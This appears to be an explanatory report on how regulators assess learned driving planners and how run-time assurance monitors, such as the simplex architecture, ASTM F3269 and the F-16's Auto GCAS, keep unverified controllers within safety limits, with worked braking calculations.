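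The manufacturer also submits a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must show that its simulator is credible. This is very important for a planner, because simulated drivers who always give way would make an aggressive planner look safe. The authority can then run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would let assessors choose test scenarios inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its boundary or beyond it. Another Commission proposal lists four factors for judging whether the tests cover enough, none of them sufficient alone: the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road.

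After deployment, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety-related events to the authorities. Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety data. In-service reporting is better suited to finding crashes and near misses than to finding a planner that takes gaps that are slightly too small at thousands of junctions without hitting anyone.

These duties leave much to the assessor's judgment. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Regulators are still working out how the requirements and assessment provisions fit together. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation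 No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

### The competent and careful driver

The most important requirement for a learned planner is that it match a human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes the January 2026 draft of the global regulation as requiring performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Shoosmiths describes nearly the same requirement in the adopted rules, along with a separate duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

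Because the benchmark is a careful driver, a manufacturer cannot defend its car by showing that it drives no worse than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. The benchmark sets a minimum level of safety, which a car can meet while driving in ways that no person would, for instance by watching every direction at once.

The Scottish Law Commission set out three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and safer than the average human driver. Some people it consulted thought all three were too low, and others wanted a measurable standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 nevertheless uses almost the same phrase as the UN rules, "careful and competent human drivers".

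The main objection is still about measurement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft did not define the baseline or explain how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence, and it wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios. The group represents the companies that would have to comply, but its criticism is right. The criteria it proposes would also require someone to decide what a careful driver does in each scenario.

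In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would make the initial choice of benchmark. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), they should explain how they determine and apply it, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour.

In its simplest form, a reference driver is a calculation of whether a model driver would have avoided a crash. Suppose the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so it stops in 30 metres. If a child steps out 35 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time, and an automated car that hits the child fails the comparison. But with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the reference driver needs 37 metres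 and also hits the child. The choice of reaction time may seem technical, but here a half-second difference changes what the law would require.

This model also starts too late to include precautions taken before an emergency. A careful driver passing a row of parked vans near a school might already have slowed to 30 km/h, and would then need only about 14 metres to stop with the one-second reaction time. A behaviour-based approach could include that precaution by listing what careful drivers do before an emergency, but somebody would have to write the list, and it would have to cover the judgements at the junction that led the developers to use recordings.

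The driver in the rule also differs from the drivers in the recordings, because the rule judges the planner against an ideal driver, while imitation learning trains it on real drivers, with their habits. A manufacturer might try to reduce this difference by recording only professional instructors. It would still need evidence that the instructors were careful in the recorded situations, and that the planner learned their care and not merely their speeds. The rules also give a planner no credit for having learned from people. A planner trained entirely in simulation, on a reward function that engineers wrote, has to meet the same benchmark.

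### Obeying traffic law

The draft's other reference to human conduct was a requirement that the system "shall comply with traffic rules". Under this requirement, the system must stop at the stop line regardless of what the recorded drivers did.

Traffic law is less helpful when the car has to decide whether to go, because rules for human drivers often use words such as "safe", "reasonable" and "due care", which leave the decision to the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that such rules cannot serve as an objective federal standard in the United States, where states and localities write them. It also says that regulating a different version of the software for every jurisdiction would be impracticable. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, instead wants an explicit duty to obey all applicable traffic safety laws wherever a vehicle operates,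 with documents that explain how the system handles local differences.

The association's position is more convincing for rules with a clear answer, such as speed limits and stop lines. Human drivers have to follow local law when they cross a state border, and it would be odd to exempt a company. The industry's objection is stronger for rules that depend on judgement, because no document can list in advance what "safe to proceed" means at every junction.

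Other duties can conflict with caution. The January draft barred the system from causing collisions, while the draft of Regulation No. 185 also addressed unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal for guidance on disruption, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats normal interaction as acceptable even when other road users have to adjust their speed, for example when a car waits to make an unprotected turn.

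Suppose vehicles pass at random on the road the planner must cross, one every six seconds on average. If the planner requires a gap of at least τ seconds, its average wait is 6(e^(τ/6) − 1) − τ seconds. The wait is about 3 seconds for a five-second gap, 9 for an eight-second gap and 26 for a twelve-second gap. Longer gaps make crossing safer but annoy everyone waiting behind. The rules forbid both dangerous impatience and unreasonable disruption, but they do not give a rate at which a manufacturer may trade safety against disruption. A reward function has to contain such a rate, so in practice the developer either sets it or inherits it from recordings of people driving, where it is implicit.

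### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept, and they require the manufacturer to report data from vehicles in use. An approval authority that doubts how a planner chooses gaps in traffic can ask for more evidence or refuse approval.

American manufacturers self-certify to federal standards, which must by law be objective. Sidley reports that the US does not yet have a federal regulation for automated driving systems comparable to the EU's. A manufacturer therefore certifies features such as lights and brakes, but has no federal standard for certifying the planner's choices.

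The main federal remedy is a recall, which does not depend on any standard. This suits learned behaviour in one respect, because a recall can address a problem that nobody foresaw or wrote a requirement against. The drawback is that the evidence often comes from public roads, after people have been exposed to the risk. A slightly poor trade-off between delay and danger is also much harder to recognise as a defect than a clear pattern such as running red lights, because any one decision can look defensible.

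American regulators helped draft the global regulation, but it does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a domestic process for adopting some or all of a global regulation, and must give written notice if they decide they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 the agency invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, driving skills and the traffic laws of different jurisdictions, with a deadline of 31 July 2027.

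AAMVA wants NHTSA to go further and require independent review of safety cases, with pre-approval and public summaries. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies, in effect, that regulating a company's internal processes does not guarantee any level of safety, and that outside review still depends on the reviewers' judgement. Both points are true, but self-certification depends on the judgement of people who work for the company that wants to sell the car. There is a good case for having someone outside the company review a component with no written objective.

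China's representative told UN regulators in January that the country's regulation would build on the draft and add more specific provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Does anyone have to disclose the reward function?

None of these texts appears to expressly require manufacturers to disclose or justify a reward function, or to explain their choice of demonstrators. Manufacturers could still be asked about both under more general duties.

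Under PAS 8800, both recordings for imitation learning and the human comparisons that developers use to fit a reward function count as datasets. A team that follows the specification has to write requirements for these data and validate them. An assessor could reasonably ask why the team recorded taxi drivers rather than driving instructors, or why people from one city rated manoeuvres for cars sold in another. But the headings in PAS 8800 do not mention demonstrators or raters, so a team could concentrate on weather, road types and label errors instead. Carmakers also do not have to follow the specification unless a law or contract requires it.

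Assessors are more likely to overlook a fitted reward function. It normally stays on the developer's computers, and ISO excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle from the scope of PAS 8800, though developers may use PAS 8800 as a reference where they have no better guidance. PAS 8800 also gives no specific guidance on software tools that themselves use AI. A reward function that scores a planner's behaviour during training arguably falls under both exclusions. An assessor's best basis for examining it is a separate clause on confidence in the tools used to build AI models, which is similar to EASA's principle on qualifying tools.

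Under the UN rules, the safety case gives an assessor the best chance to question how a component's objective was inferred. A manufacturer that relies on the quality of its demonstrators to show that it meets the human-driver benchmark must support that claim. But it can also leave the demonstrators out of the safety case and rely on test results. That may be reasonable for stopping at a line, where the tests have a clear pass mark. It is less reasonable for choosing gaps in traffic, where the assessor would be judging the results of a trade-off without seeing how the developer set it.

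Two proposals from October 2026, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, could change this. Japan wants regulators to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It plans to identify the issues and discuss whether these systems need their own requirements before drafting amendments. A duty to document training objectives would fit into that work, but Japan's proposal does not include one.

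The Netherlands proposes an AI management system, a set of company processes covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Auditors could then look at how a manufacturer selects demonstrators or checks a reward function. But the Dutch plan aims to avoid separate approval for each model update. If a manufacturer refitted its reward function to new human ratings, its cars could weigh delay against danger differently. The audit would cover the procedure for making that change, and nobody outside the company would have to approve the new balance.

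## How does a run-time monitor bound an unverified component?

A run-time monitor bounds an unverified component by switching control to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The monitor does not depend on how the component works or what objective it learned, so it still applies if a manufacturer retrains its planner or refits its reward function. Engineers specify the limits the system must stay within, and assessors can check the monitor and the simple controller against those limits with ordinary methods. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and much of it derives from the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s.

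### The simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but cannot prove it of a fast and complicated one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks in a single pass that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always sorted, however many mistakes the fast program contains.

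Vehicles are harder, because there is often no way to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's solution was to check only whether the vehicle would still be in a state that the simple controller could handle after carrying out the command. If it might not be, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, Sha wrote, "we give it the benefit of doubt", so a command that passes may still be a poor one.

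The complex controller is the capable component that nobody has verified. It could be a learned planner or even a person, such as the hospital patient who operates a morphine pump in one of Sha's examples. The simple controller, or fallback, does less, but engineers can verify it. A decision module, which contains the monitor, chooses which of the two controls the vehicle. Sha saw the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

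Simplex began as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without shutting anything down. The usual protection was to have several computers run the same program and vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explained why this makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead combined components that can behave differently as long as each meets the same basic requirements. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a machine for making semiconductors.

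### Safe states and recoverable states

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot avoid doing so. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish two sets of states, where a state is a list of numbers such as position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system, under a particular controller, never leaves once inside. The car near the wall is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

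The recoverable set is the safe set that belongs to the fallback. Let A be the constraint set, and let φ(t; x) be the state the vehicle reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The recoverable set is then

R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }.

The range of states in which the complex controller can operate depends on the fallback as well as the vehicle. A fallback that can brake and swerve may recover from states where braking alone would fail, so the complex controller can operate in a wider range.

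For simple dynamics, engineers can write the recoverable set as a formula. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, a 2017 paper on simplex systems that restart after faults, describes a design whose recoverable set is an ellipsoid. For more complicated systems, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system starting on one side of a boundary never crosses it. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that such methods can become intractable when the state has many variables, and that the sets they produce may be much smaller than the true one.

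The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state at every check, far enough ahead to reach a state that engineers already know to be safe. For a car, that could be a standstill in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe state has to be something like a circle that it can keep flying. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it needs more on-board computing power, and its predictions become less reliable further into the future. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off, between computing load and excessive caution, across current ways of deriving the switching rule.

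### The switching condition and its proof

The monitor checks the vehicle only at intervals, so it has to act before the vehicle reaches the edge of the recoverable set. It hands control to the fallback if any action allowed before the next check could take the vehicle out of the set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to implement this. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step, and the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the vehicle is outside the smaller set.

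A less cautious monitor checks only the command the complex controller has proposed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this monitor as working out what would happen if the complex controller acted for one interval and the fallback then took over. It interrupts less often, but it must receive the command in time to check it, and the vehicle must carry out exactly that command.

The proof that the vehicle stays safe is by induction, one check at a time:

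1. The vehicle starts in the recoverable set.
2. Suppose it is in the set at some check. If the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge, then no allowed action could take the vehicle out of the set before the next check, so it will still be inside.
3. If the monitor hands over instead, the fallback keeps the vehicle in the set, because that is how the set is defined.
4. Either way, the vehicle is still in the set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every check after that.

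Since the recoverable set lies inside the constraint set, the vehicle never breaks a safety limit. The proof uses no fact about the complex controller except the physical limits on what it can make the vehicle do, so it holds whether the controller is a well-trained network or issues random commands.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extended the proof to systems whose fallback is also unverified. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping. The decision module stores the sequence only if it can establish that following it would keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If the next proposal fails the check or arrives late, the vehicle follows the stored sequence. The induction holds because a safe sequence is always in storage. This removes the need to verify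 the fallback in advance, but the decision module has to do much more work while the vehicle is moving.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could satisfy their safety theorem by rejecting every new proposal. They therefore proved a second theorem, which gives conditions for the complex controller to keep control throughout. Its commands must always leave a way to recover, the fallback must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence it receives. The last two conditions are demanding, and a system that doesn't meet them will sometimes interrupt a planner that was doing nothing dangerous.

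### A car and a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the planner could accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

Stopping from the car's present state takes 43.3 metres:

- During the brake delay, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
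- While braking, it travels 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.

If the obstacle is at least that far away, the car is in the recoverable set. But a monitor that waited for the distance to fall to 43.3 metres could act too late, because the planner might accelerate just after a check. Allowing for one more interval gives a longer distance:

- Before the next check, the car travels up to 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
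- Its speed could by then be 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
- During the brake delay, it travels 20.2 × 0.5 = 10.1 metres.
- While braking, it travels 20.2² ÷ (2 × 6) = 34.0 metres.

The total is 46.1 metres, so the monitor must hand over at any check where the obstacle is closer than that. In general, for speed v, check interval T, worst-case acceleration a, brake delay δ and braking b, the handover distance is

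D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)δ + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b.

Suppose the obstacle is 46.2 metres away at one check, so the monitor leaves the planner in control. If the planner holds its speed, the car is 44.2 metres away at the next check, the monitor hands over control, and the car stops about 0.9 metres short. If the planner instead accelerates as hard as it can, the car stops about 9 centimetres short. That is safe under the proof, though a sensible engineer would add a buffer.

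Longer delays are expensive at this speed, as are more pessimistic assumptions. Each row of the table changes one number in the example.

| Change to the example | Handover distance |
|---|---|
| None | 46.1 m |
| The car keeps accelerating during the brake delay | 49.8 m |
| The brake delay is 1 second | 56.2 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds | 57.5 m |
| The road is slippery and braking is 3 m/s² | 80.1 m |

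Each extra tenth of a second of brake delay adds about two metres. The same delay between checks adds slightly more, because the planner can go on accelerating until the next check. The extra distance also disrupts ordinary driving, because a monitor that hands over at 56 metres will interrupt some approaches in which the planner was about to brake comfortably at 50.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If the monitor is designed for braking of 6 m/s² on a road that allows only 3, it hands over at 46.1 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. A physical failure can also change how a system moves, so that the original simplex design no longer works, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex*. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by including a range of possible disturbances in the model and requiring the fallback to cope with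 all of them. They then have to justify the range, and a wide one makes the monitor more cautious, as the last row of the table shows.

The guarantee depends just as much on sensing. If the sensors overestimate the distance by two metres, the monitor hands over two metres late, so engineers have to add the largest plausible error to the handover distance. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the monitor leaves it out of the calculation. The proof also does not cover a child who steps out 35 metres ahead, unless engineers defined the recoverable set to allow for people who might step out. Otherwise, the car is outside the set as soon as the child steps out.

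The monitor and the fallback also have to run on time. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, which an operating system crash can prevent. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must be unable to corrupt the simple controller. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on separate hardware, but separate computers can still share a power supply or a camera. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore leaves the analysis of shared sensors, power, processors and communications to the safety case, which must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough.

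In the standard design, engineers must also have verified the fallback against every limit that matters. Hard braking protects the car from an obstacle in front but may expose it to a lorry behind. Hobbs and colleagues use "innocuity" for the requirement that an intervention must not cause some other unacceptable harm. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace questioned whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. They clearly can for braking before a stationary obstacle, since the whole calculation fits on one line. It is harder for a fallback that has to choose a safe place to stop in moving traffic.

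### Returning control

The decision module also needs a rule for giving control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the switching condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. The release condition might be that a fixed time has passed, the vehicle has reached a particular state, or a person has looked at the problem.

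An unlatched rule can make the car lurch. In the example where the monitor hands over at 44.2 metres, the switching condition clears when the car has slowed to about 1.2 m/s, roughly a metre from the obstacle. If the planner then accelerates, the monitor hands over again at the next check, and the cycle can repeat until the car stops. This repeated switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

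*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents rapid switching between controllers with a dwell time, a minimum period during which the fallback stays in control so that the vehicle can settle. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines simplex with separate conditions for stopping and restarting the complex controller, so engineers can make the restart condition stricter. The safety proof holds under any of these rules, provided that the monitor never returns control when the switching condition would immediately take it away. But if the fallback stays in control too long, it can leave a car stopped in a live traffic lane when the complex controller could have driven it away.

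### Filters that adjust each command

Simplex replaces the complex controller's command entirely, whereas a safety filter changes it as little as possible. At each step, the filter takes the controller's proposed command and finds the closest one that satisfies a safety condition. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the condition is

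dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. The safety margin h may shrink, but each second it can lose at most a fixed proportion of what remains. At the boundary, where h is zero, it cannot shrink at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a system that starts with a positive margin never reaches a negative one. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, the vehicle must always have at least one command available that satisfies the condition.

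Take the same car, ignoring the brake delay for simplicity. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and b the strongest braking, so that h = d − v² ÷ 2b is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If u is the commanded acceleration, the condition becomes

u ≤ b(γh ÷ v − 1).

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, h is 16.7 metres. With γ set to 1 per second, the command must be at most −1 m/s². If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. If the planner commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches −6 m/s², which is full braking, so the car always has a permitted command.

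If the planner holds its speed, this filter starts to overrule it at 53 metres. A switching monitor, also without the brake delay, would intervene at 36 metres and brake as hard as possible. With γ set to 2, the filter would intervene at 43 metres and brake more sharply later. Hobbs and colleagues compared both approaches in simulation on a similar stopping problem and found the filters slightly more conservative.

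Filters are also harder to build. The function h must respond directly to the command, so it cannot use the distance d alone, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. The car must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the solver finds no permitted command. They credit filters with avoiding the chattering that switching can cause, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering among the drawbacks of filters and favours simplex where computing power is limited. Switching has an advantage for certification because assessors can check its logic and its fallback separately, without also verifying an optimiser.

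### How ASTM F3269-21 makes this a means of compliance

ASTM International, a standards organisation, set requirements for run-time assurance in aircraft. The second edition of its standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), appeared in 2021. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but thinks it may also suit some aspects of crewed ones. ASTM calls the unverified component the Complex Function, a term that covers anything that has not been through accepted aerospace assurance, including machine learning. Four kinds of trusted component surround it.

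| Component | What it does | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other trusted parts can rely on | Compares the distance readings from two sensors |
| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function should be in control | Compares the distance with 46.1 metres |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function | Sends either the planner's command or the fallback's |
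| Recovery Function | Produces outputs intended to keep the system in a safe state | Brakes at 6 m/s² |

The designer sets two kinds of limit, predefined bounds and trigger thresholds. ASTM defines predefined bounds as the acceptable limits that keep the system safe, and counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The trigger threshold comes before the bound and leaves enough time to recover. For the car, touching the obstacle would violate a bound, and the trigger threshold at 20 m/s is 46.1 metres.

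*ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's second edition by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on it, explains how these parts limit where the Complex Function may operate. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the applicant must develop it or prohibit operation there. An aircraft whose recovery function needs 500 feet to pull up could not use its learned autopilot below that height, however well the autopilot had performed in tests.

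The assurance level of the trusted parts depends on what the Complex Function does. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a safety-critical function that would need level A, so the parts that bound it must also meet level A. If those parts are software and the applicant follows DO-178C, all 71 level A objectives that Holloway counted would apply to them. Run-time assurance therefore applies the same standard of rigour to components that are small enough to meet it.

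In return, ASTM allows a Complex Function that has no evidence from the usual software and hardware assurance processes. It can be a commercial product or a car part, and its source code can be unavailable. The second edition also lets applicants upgrade the Complex Function after the initial certification with as little change to the approval as possible, which helps when developers retrain a component often. The induction proof supports such upgrades because it does not depend on which version is installed. However, an upgrade that came with more powerful actuators would need a new analysis, because the proof depends on what the component can physically make the aircraft do.

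To comply with the standard, the applicant derives requirements for the run-time assurance system from it, adds them to the specification of the larger system, and then validates and verifies them. This gives an assessor written requirements to trace and test, which a learned planner alone does not provide. These requirements do not have to state what the planner should pursue. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so developers have to handle that separately. An aviation authority must also accept the method for the specific aircraft.

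Such an approval is easy to misunderstand. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against treating run-time assurance as a way to certify a complex flight controller, because it ensures only the safety of the operation. The controller inside may be as unreliable as it was before, so a poster by Barron Associates (2014), an engineering company that worked on run-time assurance for the US Air Force, was less accurate when it equated a protected system with a "fully certified system".

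For this reason, the 2017 first edition of F3269 still told manufacturers to design and test the Complex Function to perform as intended. It also treated repeated use of a recovery function during one mission as a possible sign that the Complex Function was performing badly. Hobbs and colleagues likewise do not regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Run-time assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. They advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller could meet the requirements alone, in which case the aircraft needs neither the complex controller nor the monitor.

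## What has run-time assurance achieved in practice?

Run-time assurance has saved lives in fighter aircraft, where it guards against human pilots' mistakes. The evidence for learned components is much thinner. It consists mainly of tests on a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft, a study of simplified collision-avoidance software, and brief descriptions from companies that make self-driving systems.

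### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

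Auto GCAS is a simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The designers chose a single fixed manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and that pilots already knew from training.

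Auto GCAS makes the same calculation whether the pilot has passed out, is disoriented or is concentrating on a target. Its record on the F-16 is therefore good evidence that a monitor can bound a controller without information about its aims. That record is not direct evidence about learned controllers, because Auto GCAS contains no machine learning (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023).

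Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli arm said it had saved at least that many in a speech reported on 2 December in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The higher count was already circulating in 2023, so either the system has saved nobody since then or people are quoting an old number. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later.

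Customers seem convinced by Auto GCAS. Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the U.S. Navy plans to install it on two types of jet.

### Nuisance activations

An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that pulls up too early can spoil a mission. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) calls interventions nuisances if they are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. An Auto GCAS intervention is not a nuisance if an alert pilot would already have acted.

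To quantify that, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late for a recovery to clear the ground. In a dive like the student's, the aircraft descends at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

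The design therefore depends on what pilots want, through this one number. Engineers inferred it from human behaviour and could make it a requirement that anyone could test, because what pilots wanted could be expressed as a single time in seconds.

There appears to be no public count of nuisance activations in service, although the system has to record every activation. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by autumn 2010. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 per pull-up, provided the test dives were independent and resembled real emergencies.

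How safe that makes the aircraft depends on how often the backup is needed. Suppose pilots would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours. A backup that fails one time in 560 would reduce this to once in 56 million hours. But if an untested planner headed for the ground once an hour, the same backup would allow a crash about every 560 hours. The induction proof for simplex holds however bad the complex controller is, but a real monitor sometimes fails, and it has to step in more often when the controller is bad.

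The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the collision-avoidance system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot had warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

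This order makes sense when the pilot is usually right. It would be harder to defend for a monitor that checks an unverified planner, because the monitor may need to interrupt much more often. There may also be nobody on board to overrule a false alarm.

The monitor also needs reliable data. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed inertial navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting equipment and does not act if it finds a failure. A pilot's eyes and a stored map seldom fail for the same reason, an advantage that monitors of learned components often lack.

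### Pilots who tried to break the limits

Auto GCAS mostly protects pilots who do not intend to crash. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for research, against pilot commands meant to violate the filter's limits.

The filter blends the pilot's command with a recovery command, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the recovery manoeuvre does. The filter raises λ as the aircraft approaches the edge of its recoverable set, so the pilot loses authority gradually. Unlike the usual design based on control barrier functions, the filter does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

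In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within every limit the team set on g-force, altitude and position. The adversarial inputs make this a more relevant test for learned controllers than ordinary flying, because the limits held when the controller's aim conflicted with them. But five flights can cover only a small part of what a network might command over years of service.

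### A neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace has applied run-time assurance to a learned component. In the design Cofer presented in 2020, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and other software uses that estimate to steer.

Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance. One integrates velocity from GPS, another finds the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third integrates acceleration from inertial sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Inertial sensing is the last resort because a constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² puts the position out by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 9 metres after 30.

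A contingency manager then uses the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping point to order normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Halting keeps the aircraft on the runway, but a stationary aircraft there is itself a hazard, so the designers also required the system to minimise unnecessary stops. Slowing down is often enough. At 10 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², an aircraft needs 25 metres to stop, and if it is heading 5 degrees off the line, it drifts about 2.2 metres sideways. At 5 m/s it needs only about 6 metres and drifts about half a metre. The lower speed also gives the network time to improve its estimate.

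Collins tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation does not give rates of missed interventions or unnecessary stops, so it demonstrates the design without measuring its reliability.

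The design's main strength is its use of different sensors. Low sun could mislead the network and the image-processing monitor at once, because both need a camera, but it does not affect GPS or inertial sensing. Another monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after a temporary slowdown.

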